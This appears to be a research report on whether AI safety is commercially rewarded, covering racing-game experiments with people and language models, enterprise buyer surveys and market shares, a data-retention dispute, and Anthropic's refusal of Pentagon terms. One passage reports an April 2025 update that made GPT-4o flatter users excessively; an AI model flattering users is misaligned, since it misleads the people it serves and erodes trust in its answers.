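| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, both companies earn slightly more if they both race, so they face no dilemma. At 60% and 90%, the table is a stag hunt, in which a company does best by being safe if its rival is safe too. But players can vary their moves, and a single unsafe move beats a rival that is always safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that move carries a 10% risk and raises a player's expected earnings from 59 points to about 99.

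Under these rules, the companies compete on capability alone. The prize goes to whoever is ahead, no customer can choose the more careful company, and no regulator can punish the less careful one. A setback hurts only the company that suffers it, unlike the shared disasters in Fudenberg and Koh's models. The experiment can show how people behave in such a race for a £2 prize, but not whether AI developers are in one.

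### What people did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often people made unsafe moves. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants made unsafe moves about 56% of the time at both levels of risk.

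The researchers then added the group with a maximum risk of 10%, which acted unsafely 64% of the time. This was significantly more than either of the other groups in a simple comparison, but not in analyses that adjusted for participants' sex, age, nationality and willingness to take risks. The three groups also played on different dates and had different mixes of nationalities. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group.

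Even at 10%, participants made safe moves 36% of the time, although racing has the higher payoff at that level. They may have wanted to be careful, misunderstood the payoffs, or preferred an option because it was labelled "SAFE". The experiment can't separate these explanations.

After their hypotheses failed, the researchers ran exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, which produced the study's main findings. The clearest is that people responded to what their rival had just done. The researchers used a logistic regression to estimate how each circumstance changes the odds of an unsafe move. A rival's unsafe move in the previous round has a coefficient of 0.607, which multiplies the odds by $e^{0.607}$, or about 1.8. A player with a 50% chance of being unsafe after a rival's safe move would have a 65% chance after an unsafe one.

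That estimate is for a player whose own last move was safe. If the player's last move was also unsafe, the coefficients imply that the odds rise 2.7-fold. But in the preregistered type of analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline rate of unsafe moves, the increase is only 1.3-fold and just misses statistical significance (p = 0.057). People probably copied their rivals, but how strongly is uncertain.

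The evidence that falling behind makes people unsafe is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just been safe, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by 34%. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it stops being significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first move. Adding up the coefficients shows that the effect also depends on what happened in the previous round:

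| Previous round | Change in the odds of an unsafe move for each step behind |
|---|---|
| Both players safe | +34% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | +8% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | −16% |
| Both players unsafe | −19% |

Players who were behind after making an unsafe move were, if anything, less likely to make another. A full step is a large gap in this game, because a player falls that far behind only by playing safe in two more rounds than the rival.

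Two features of the design make it hard to measure whether being behind leads players to take more risks. Cautious players tend to fall behind because they are cautious, which could hide such an effect. On the other hand, only winners can suffer a setback, so a player who is too far behind to catch up risks nothing by making unsafe moves, whereas a real developer that cuts corners can have an accident in second place. A better test would put some players behind at random. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) varied players' starting positions in a laboratory race, though it studied research spending rather than safety.

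The odds of making unsafe moves later were also about 1.2 times as high for players whose first move was unsafe, though this result is only borderline significant.

### Why copying a rival can pay

To explain these patterns, Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players who tend to switch to strategies that earn more. Of the four strategies, one always plays safe, one always plays unsafe, and two copy the rival's last move. The two copying strategies differ only in their first move, which is safe for one and unsafe for the other.

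When players reliably switch to better strategies, always being unsafe is the most common strategy at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, most players start unsafe and then copy their rival, and at 90% most start safe and then copy their rival. Always being safe never takes over, because a rival can beat it with one unsafe move.

When the risk of a setback is 90%, losing the race can bring higher expected earnings than winning it, even though the whole prize goes to whoever is ahead. Suppose one player starts safe and then copies its opponent, who is always unsafe. The copier falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there. After nine rounds, it has earned 16.6 points and faces no risk of a setback. The winner has 118.4 points but a 90% chance of losing them all, so its expected earnings are 11.8.

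The simulation shows how copying could survive in a race, but it fits the data loosely. If players reliably switch to better strategies, it predicts unsafe moves 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of risk, while the participants' rates were 64%, 56% and 56%. To get close to those rates, the researchers had to make switching much more random. In the version that fits best, a player comparing two strategies picks the better one only 62% of the time when it earns 50 points more. The researchers also chose the four strategies after seeing how people played. However, the simulation did lead them to expect a clearer difference at lower risk, so they added the 10% group, which was indeed less safe.

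### What AI models did

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same two-player game to seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, most of them small and cheap to run. Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, which produced 420 records of individual play to compare with 340 from the human experiment.

In the first five rounds, people made unsafe moves 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5 nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22%, Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4 nano at 54%. They also responded to risk in different ways. The rates below cover whole races, except that those for people leave out the first round:

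| Player | Unsafe at 10% maximum risk | Unsafe at 60% | Unsafe at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every round when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%. Its overall unsafe rate of 33% implies that it was also safe at 60%. At each level, this choice earns the two companies the most together if neither changes its behaviour. But two copies of one model can both be safe without having to trust each other because they are likely to make the same choice, which rival companies can't rely on doing.

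GPT-5.4 nano had almost the same average as people but didn't play like them. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model on each group's choices to predict its next move. The rival's last move carried 48% of the weight in the predictions for people, 7% for GPT-5.4 nano and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5.

People also played in more varied ways than the models. The researchers sorted the records into 11 common patterns, all of which appeared among people. Two patterns covered all of Claude Opus 5's records and 93% of Claude Sonnet 5's, while three covered 95% of GPT-5 nano's. A simulation that uses copies of one model in place of many companies would therefore miss much of the variety among human players.

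The models' instructions had a far larger effect than anything in the human experiment. In a separate set of races, the researchers told the model that each company's executive had one of six levels of risk tolerance, from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised the rate of unsafe moves by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If a company used such a model to help plan strategy, the wording of the model's instructions could matter more than the competition.

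It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model that wasn't one of the seven, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of those that required it to update the state of the race after a move and 17% of those about expected payoffs. Its rate of unsafe moves varied from 0% to about 33% when the same game was presented through different stories. The larger models may have understood the game better, but the researchers didn't give them this test.

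### Races with more companies

In the theoretical models, more competitors usually make a race more dangerous. Pham and colleagues tested this with two OpenAI models in 180 races between three, four or five companies:

| Model | Unsafe with 3 companies | Unsafe with 4 | Unsafe with 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-5 nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |

Neither model became steadily less safe as more companies joined. GPT-5.4 nano was unsafe much more often in these races than against a single rival, where it averaged about 55%, but the researchers didn't design the two sets of races to be comparable.

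Adding companies also changes the payoffs. If every company is safe throughout, each earns 1 point per round with two companies but loses 0.2 with five, and its share of the tied prize falls from 50 points to 20. Pulling ahead of safe rivals therefore adds 80 points to a company's prize when it has four rivals, compared with 50 when it has one. The incentive to race grows with each added company, but the two models didn't respond to it consistently.

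When GPT-5 nano was given no description of its executive, it took more risks when it was behind, making unsafe moves 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the description called for a lot of risk, the order reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. This may be because unsafe moves put a company in the lead, so the leaders are mostly companies that were already taking risks. Position made little difference to how often GPT-5.4 nano made unsafe moves.

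### Adding governments, regulators and users

Role-played simulations can include factors other than speed and safety. In the board game Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI developers in a race between the United States and China. Ross Gruetzemacher, who works on the game, told Axios in *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that the race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. Players can sometimes prioritize safety if they treat it as part of national security. A government that sees safety this way could reward a careful developer even if the developer's customers didn't.

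These sessions are useful for finding possibilities that a simple game leaves out, but they are weak evidence of how often those possibilities would occur. Players know they are taking part in an exercise about AI, and the designers decide which moves are available and what each one leads to.

Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, ran a more controlled test with two older language models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. In each game, one of them played the user, the developer and the regulator from Alalawi and colleagues' model of AI regulation. In some games, the user knew the regulator's reputation and could refuse AI systems that a careless regulator had approved.

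In single-round games, users played by GPT-4o became more trusting when they knew the regulator's reputation, and the developers and regulators it played behaved better. With Mistral Large, the same information led users to reject AI and developers to ignore the rules. In ten-round games without this information, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative and became less so, while cooperation among Mistral Large's players dipped and then recovered.

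Results that depend this much on the choice of model are a poor guide to how human users would respond to a regulator's reputation. The game also has only one developer, so users can reject an unsafe system but can't switch to a safer rival.

### Buyers who can pay to protect others

Economists have tested whether buyers will pay for the safety of third parties, in experiments that did not involve AI. Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015), in *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, set up a laboratory market in which the cheapest way to make a product harmed people who were neither buying nor selling. Companies could avoid the harm by spending more to make the product.

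The plan for a later study, *The Causal Effect of Income Growth on Consumer Social Responsibility*, gives typical numbers for a market of this kind. A product is worth 70 to a buyer however much harm it does, and six outsiders share the loss equally. Each extra 1 a company spends on production reduces each outsider's loss by 1, or 6 in total. A buyer who cares only about money would always choose the cheapest product.

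In an experiment in Switzerland, Bartling and colleagues found that many consumers and companies kept choosing products that did less harm, and that these products sold at higher prices. FORRT's replication page for the study, *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, lists a successful replication from 2019. In the 2019 experiment, it made little difference whether the harm fell on a few people or was spread over many.

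This is evidence against the assumption that customers don't value safeguards that protect other people. Under that assumption, the only developer to adopt such a safeguard loses part of its market, as in the earlier market-share example. If customers believed the developer had adopted the safeguard, and valued it as much as the capability lost by adding it, the developer would keep its full share.

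Such generosity is easier in the laboratory, however, because the experimenters set the size of the harm and the more responsible product is just as useful to the buyer. A company choosing an AI model would have to estimate an uncertain harm, often from the developer's own account, and might have to accept a less capable model.

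## What customers say and what they buy

Companies that buy AI models often say that security and trust matter about as much as performance, but they have spent mostly on the models that do their work best, especially in programming. Trust and capability are hard to tell apart, though, because a model that makes fewer mistakes is both more capable and easier to trust.

### What company buyers say

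In 2024 Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, asked companies why they had switched to a new language model. Willison (2024) quotes the results: 46% mentioned security and safety, 44% price, 42% performance and 41% expanded capabilities.

Security and safety came first partly because of how Menlo divided the answers. Companies could give several reasons, and "performance" and "expanded capabilities" both describe a more capable model. Between 42% and 83% of companies gave at least one of those two reasons, depending on how many gave both. "Security and safety" also combines protecting the buyer, such as by keeping its data secret, with protecting third parties.

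Menlo Ventures surveyed 150 technical leaders at large companies and well-funded start-ups for its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025). Over the previous year, two thirds had upgraded to a newer model from the same developer, 23% hadn't changed models, and only 11% had changed developer. Menlo concluded that buyers switch for performance, not price. Within a month of Claude 4's release, 45% of Anthropic's users had adopted the new Claude Sonnet, and the share using Claude 3.5 Sonnet had fallen from 83% to 16%. As in the OpenRouter data, the new model mostly replaced the same developer's older ones, which again suggests that a developer loses few existing customers if it is briefly delayed.

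In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) report a survey of 100 senior executives at some of the world's largest companies. All three work for a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. The executives said they used Anthropic's models for programming and data analysis because the models' capabilities had improved rapidly. In answer to another question, 65% said they preferred to buy from an established supplier when it offered an AI product, and they gave trust, easier integration and simpler purchasing as reasons. This kind of trust helps a company like Microsoft, which has sold software to these customers for decades, whether or not its AI is safer than anyone else's.

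About 80% of the executives were also comfortable using models hosted directly by their developers, up from about 40% in March 2024. If customers come to trust all the leading developers more, the market grows, but no developer gains an advantage over the others.

The polling company Morning Consult measured which buying situations bring each AI brand to mind. A positive score means that buyers connect a brand with a situation more often than its general prominence would predict. Pink reports in *Anthropic's Enterprise AI Advantage* that Anthropic scored +6 among business managers for governance that can withstand an audit and +3 for reliability. But for "Trustworthy AI", the situation that most often leads companies to consider buying, it scored only −1 among business managers and +1 among IT managers. Its scores for delivering measurable value were −7 and −5. These results suggest that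 buyers credit Anthropic with careful procedures but don't find it especially trustworthy overall. Pink doesn't give the number of managers surveyed, and about half of them had never used Anthropic's products.

None of these surveys shows how much money or capability a buyer would give up for safety. A conjoint experiment can measure this by having people choose repeatedly between suppliers that differ in several ways. Suppose that a $10 rise in the monthly price lowers the log-odds of choosing a supplier by 0.5, and that a clean safety record raises them by 0.4. The safety record is then worth $8 a month to the average buyer. Researchers could also vary privacy and protection against misuse separately, to find out whether buyers would pay to protect other people or only themselves. The choices would still be hypothetical, so data on actual purchases are better evidence where they exist.

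### Who gets the money

The most widely quoted market shares come from Menlo Ventures' *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025). Menlo surveyed about 500 American business decision-makers and combined their answers with its own model of the market. It estimated that Anthropic's share of business spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 24% in 2024 and 40% in 2025. From 2023 to 2025, OpenAI's share fell from 50% to 27% and Google's rose from 7% to 21%.

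Kahn (2025) reports in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* that OpenAI has disputed Menlo's figures. Kahn also reports figures that Anthropic and OpenAI gave investors in the summer of 2025. Anthropic earned $3.1 billion from selling access to its models through an API, which lets other companies' software use them, and OpenAI earned $2.9 billion. These figures support Menlo's ranking but suggest a smaller lead for Anthropic, 7% by revenue compared with 28% in Menlo's mid-2025 estimate, which measured use.

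OpenAI ranks first in other measures from the same period. Langfuse (2025), which makes software for monitoring AI applications, counted the models used by more than 20,000 organisations. *Anthropic's breakout month*, by Ramp, uses payment records from American businesses that use Ramp for corporate cards and bill payments.

| Source | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
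| Menlo Ventures | Spending on models, 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Langfuse | Use in its customers' applications, September 2025 | 7% | 55% | 13% |
| Wang and colleagues | Large companies using the developer's models, January 2026 | 44% | 78% | – |
| Ramp | Businesses paying the developer, January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | 4.5% |

Wang and colleagues also estimate that OpenAI received about 56% of the large companies' spending. The leading developer in each investor's survey is therefore the one that investor has backed. The surveys covered different customers, which could explain this without dishonesty. Wang and colleagues left out start-ups that make AI programming tools, some of which buy heavily from Anthropic. Langfuse has data only on the applications that its customers monitor.

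Payment records don't depend on what executives remember or want to admit. In October 2025, 14.3% of Ramp's businesses paid Anthropic and 35.8% paid OpenAI, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*. Anthropic moved ahead in April 2026, 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). By October 2026 it led 44.8% to 40.6%, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

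The lead of one developer over the other is more informative than their individual shares. Figures in Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* imply that both shares jumped by about seven percentage points between April and May, probably because of a change of method described in Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* Ramp also undercounts Google, because many businesses get its Gemini models through subscriptions to its office software.

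These are shares of businesses, not of spending, and a business that pays both developers counts toward both. In April, 52% of the businesses that paid either developer paid both. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the money that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers. Most of that 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Whether safety pays therefore depends heavily on what a small number of very large buyers think of it.

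Anthropic's revenue has risen too. Kahn reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was on course for nearly $10 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year. Annualised revenue is a recent month's sales multiplied by 12. *Anthropic Captures 73% of New Enterprise AI Spending, Overtaking OpenAI* put the figure at $19 billion in March 2026, when OpenAI, with its much larger consumer business, had about $25 billion. Anthropic's figure had reached $47 billion by May, according to Fortune (2026). In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion, a rate of about $67 billion a year.

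### Trust or better code

VentureBeat argues that Anthropic rose because companies trusted Claude to behave predictably, not because it was smarter. When a new model behaves differently from the last one, a company with thousands of employees may have to rewrite its instructions and retrain its staff. VentureBeat considers Anthropic's updates more consistent than OpenAI's and attributes this partly to safety research, since methods for detecting deception inside a model can also detect erratic behaviour. If so, Anthropic's work on third-party safety also makes its models safer for buyers, and customers help to pay for it.

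The evidence for this is mostly what customers say, and they usually praise safety and capability together. An engineering director at the security company Palo Alto Networks told VentureBeat that Anthropic gave safety and security a higher priority than other developers did. His company also reported building features 20% to 30% faster with Claude, which would be a good reason to buy it even if Anthropic had no reputation for safety.

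Kahn's examples also show both security and capability influencing customers. A manager at the software company Salesforce told him that its customers in finance and health care had pressed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure. The design company Figma chose Claude for a new product because it wrote better code. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, began using Claude in its office software because Claude handled spreadsheets and presentations better. Microsoft's choice is strong evidence that capability matters, because its investment gave it a reason to stay with OpenAI.

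The timing of Anthropic's growth also supports the capability explanation. Its founders left OpenAI in 2020 partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety, so the company had a reputation for caution from the start. Yet in 2023 it had only 12% of the market Menlo tracks. Menlo dates its rise from June 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and took the lead in programming. A reputation that hardly changed can't by itself explain the sudden rise. It could still have helped once the models were good enough for cautious companies to consider, in which case trust and capability would have strengthened each other's effect.

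Menlo estimated that by late 2025 Anthropic had 54% of the market for programming and OpenAI 21%. How much of Anthropic's overall lead this explains depends on programming's share of all spending on models, *w*. If a developer's share is *T* overall and *C* in programming, its share of everything else is

$$\frac{T - wC}{1 - w}$$

Menlo doesn't give *w* for spending on models. The table shows what its other estimates would imply, assuming that they all describe the same kind of spending:

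| Programming's share of spending | Anthropic's share of the rest | OpenAI's share of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36.5% | 28.5% |
| 40% | 30.7% | 31.0% |
| 60% | 19.0% | 36.0% |

If programming accounts for more than about 39% of spending, it explains Anthropic's whole lead, and OpenAI is ahead in everything else. In Menlo's data, programming tools made up 21% of spending on finished AI applications in 2025, but these tools use models very heavily, so their share of spending on the models themselves is probably higher. Kharazian found that engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October 2026. Wang and colleagues' survey also fits this explanation, since OpenAI led in general chatbots, company knowledge and customer support, while Anthropic led in software development and data analysis.

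Anthropic won among programmers, but it isn't entirely clear why. A company that lets a model change its code has to trust the model not to break anything, so some programmers may have chosen Claude because it was reliable. Differences between industries don't settle the question either. In March 2026, according to Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?*, Anthropic led among software, finance and professional services companies, and OpenAI led in every other sector. Banks and law firms have secrets to protect, so they may have chosen Anthropic because they trusted it more. But the three sectors where Anthropic led also used AI the most, so they may have noticed the better model sooner.

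Anthropic's growth slowed when customers became less satisfied with its models. Revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers disappointing. He blames several unpopular Claude models, an impressive new model from OpenAI and Anthropic's rules on storing customers' data. In August, Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reported that OpenAI was regaining ground among Ramp's business customers, which were switching developers according to performance, price and restrictions on data. Whatever reputation Anthropic had didn't keep these customers from leaving when another developer's model suited them better.

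The share of Ramp's businesses that paid SpaceXAI rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October 2026. Kharazian credits the company's programming tool, a popular agent and its large supply of computing power, and doesn't mention safety.

### Why equal scores don't mean equal models

To measure the value of trust, a researcher would compare two equally capable models from developers with different reputations. Models with the same score on a general test can differ greatly in how well they do the work a customer needs, so equal scores are not enough to identify such a pair.

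The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one index. It also gives models tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it expects of its staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on these tasks, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index.

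Their predecessors had shown the opposite pattern three weeks earlier. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the index, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that both averaged 65% on the work tasks. A researcher who used the index to match models would have been wrong both times.

The index also averages over skills that customers value differently. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly in software engineering. If software engineers do most of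 the buying, the model that ranks first overall can still be the worse product for most of the market.

Suppose researchers treat Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as equals because of their index scores, and find that customers prefer Claude at the same price. They would attribute sales to Anthropic's reputation that may have come from better work. They can't correct this simply by subtracting Epoch's 17 points, because those come from one organisation's tasks, and the models might rank in the opposite order on another company's work.

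Part of the difficulty is that "trust" can mean confidence in how well a product works. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told Kahn that many customers prefer Claude because they trust it to follow instructions and get facts right. That kind of trust is little evidence of whether customers would reward a developer for refusing a dangerous contract or delaying a release to protect strangers.

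### Comparisons that come closer

A safety incident that changed customers' opinion of a developer without changing its product could show how much that opinion affects sales. Suppose two developers' models do equally well in blind tests on customers' own tasks, and each developer receives half of those customers' spending. One developer is then found to have concealed a risk to the public. Three months later, its share is 42% among customers who heard the news and 49% among similar customers who didn't. The news has reduced its share by 7 points among those who heard it, which is equivalent to losing about 0.28 units of capability in the earlier logit example.

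The incident would have to leave prices and the model unchanged, which is rare because developers usually respond by altering the model. An experiment could avoid this problem by showing buyers identical answers under different developers' names. Any difference in what buyers would pay would come from the name, though it would reflect fashion and familiarity as well as trust.

An actual incident in April 2025 falls well short of these conditions. OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively, and withdrew it within days. VentureBeat reports that the episode disrupted companies with standardised ways of working. Yet OpenAI's share of Ramp's businesses reached a high that August and a new peak of 36.8% in December. The incident didn't drive away large numbers of business customers, but the quick withdrawal and the better models OpenAI released in the meantime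 could easily have masked a small loss of trust.

Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* comes closer to holding capability constant. It covers businesses buying AI for the first time in early 2026, which had no supplier to leave. About 70% of those choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI picked Anthropic. Yet Kharazian judged the two developers' programming tools roughly comparable, and OpenAI's was cheaper and arguably better on some tests. Anthropic was also limiting how much customers could use Claude because it didn't have enough computing power.

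In the logit example, a 70% share means that Anthropic's total advantage was worth about 0.85 units of capability, even after accounting for its higher price. Kharazian thinks part of this advantage was cultural, because Claude had become fashionable and some users liked the contrast between Anthropic and OpenAI over military contracts, which the next section examines. But "roughly comparable" is his own judgement, and Epoch's results show that two apparently equal models can differ widely. First-time buyers may also have followed the advice of programmers who already preferred Claude for its code. The 70% share is good evidence that something besides price and test scores affected sales, but it can't show how much of that was trust.

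### When customers reject a safeguard

In 2026 customers had to choose between their own privacy and a measure to protect other people. Anthropic required businesses that used its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to let it keep their data for 30 days. Stored records help a developer detect misuse that is visible only across several conversations, but they also leave customers' confidential information on someone else's computers.

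Many customers objected. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* describes a report that large technology companies were limiting their use of the most advanced models. In August, OpenAI announced a system for detecting misuse without keeping customers' data, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic said it would develop a system with similar privacy protections, according to Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026). Bonifacic's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (2026) reports that by late November, Anthropic's business customers could keep their prompts and the model's responses on their own servers.

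In the market-share example, a safeguard that protects only outsiders had no value to customers, but this one had negative value because it exposed them to a risk. A developer with such a safeguard loses customers even if its model is as capable as its rival's. If customers valued the safeguard at −0.3 and the model lost no capability, the developer's market share would fall from 50% to about 43%.

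Some companies looked for a way to avoid both developers' rules. Forlini (2026), in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy*, reported in October that more of them were turning to open-weight models. Payment records from before the dispute became public showed little sign of this shift. In June, only 5.8% of the businesses on Ramp that paid for AI used the services that offer many open-weight models, and 96% of those also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. These records miss the companies most concerned about privacy, those that download a model and run it themselves.

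Both developers could still look for misuse, but customers' objections gave them a commercial reason to find a method that intrudes less on privacy. Customers gain privacy from the new systems, but if those systems catch less misuse than stored records would, the pressure to please customers will have made other people less safe.

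## A refusal and its price: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In February 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for anything lawful. Anthropic refused to allow two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved. In response, the government tried to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and military supplier. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department.

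The refusal didn't slow Anthropic's research, so *d* was zero in the notation from the start of the report. Any gains or losses it caused fall under *g*, which covers those that don't depend on lost progress.

### What Anthropic would not allow

The fullest record of the dispute is the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but they had always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

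Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, argued that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would endanger American troops as well as civilians. He accepted that such weapons might one day be vital and offered to help make the models more reliable. The limit was therefore partly meant to protect the buyer.

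His objection to mass surveillance would apply even if the models worked perfectly. The government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a picture of any person's life. A limit on such surveillance protects citizens who have no part in Anthropic's sale to the department, so the department had little reason to value it.

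### The department's case

In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions before Claude could join GenAI.mil, the military's new AI platform. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two limits. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

The department argued that the president and the military, acting within the law, decide how to fight, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. It also had a practical worry. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. An Anthropic executive had also asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports linked the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot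 Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Michael said the question made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running.

Anthropic accepted part of this argument. Amodei wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. Anthropic also told the department it had no objection to Claude's use in the operation. Lin found that the two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't change or switch off a model the military had already installed.

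The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the German broadcaster DW. If so, the limits would have blocked little that the department wanted to do at the time, and the dispute was mainly about who would decide on such uses later. But the two sides may have meant different things by "surveillance", since Amodei was worried about methods that are currently legal. Anthropic rejected a late compromise because its wording would have let the department disregard the safeguards "at will", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

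On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Amodei called these threats contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. He refused on 26 February.

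The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on it. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, and the department told its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

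### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI (2026) said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies, and that its agreement had more guardrails than Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* states that the department may use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes". OpenAI relies on technical controls to enforce its own limits. Its models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI operates safety software, which it can update, to check for forbidden uses. OpenAI doesn't install the models on military devices, where they might control autonomous weapons.

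Anthropic's contract had banned two uses that the company couldn't detect. OpenAI could monitor its models and change its safety software, although its contract allowed every lawful use. In practice, those abilities could give a supplier more power over the military's AI than Anthropic had. The department was willing to accept this, which suggests that it objected mainly to a written ban on lawful uses, or to Anthropic itself.

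How well OpenAI's controls protect the public depends on what OpenAI would do if the department wanted a lawful use that the software blocked. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, according to Goldman's *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem* (2026). He was writing about a rival that had just won over his customer, so his opinion isn't strong evidence.

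If every leading developer had insisted on Anthropic's two limits, the department would have had to accept them or do without the best models. Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. A developer that refused alone could therefore lose the contract, and the military could still get a similar model on looser terms.

### Two courts, two answers

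Anthropic challenged the government in two courts on 9 March. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's order, and ruled for Anthropic in August. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit, the only court that can review designations under the second law, ruled 2–1 for the department in September.

| | California court, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
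|---|---|---|
| Law | A military purchasing law from 2010 | A wider supply chain law from 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An adversary might sabotage or subvert a system | Anyone might manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Why the department acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | The court struck down the designation and the wider ban | Claude stays out of the department's supply chain |

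Lin noted that the two limits had been in place for two years, during which the government gave Anthropic a top-secret security clearance. Michael had also described Anthropic as an unacceptable threat on 2 March, then emailed Amodei two days later to say they were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government's security concerns were a pretext.

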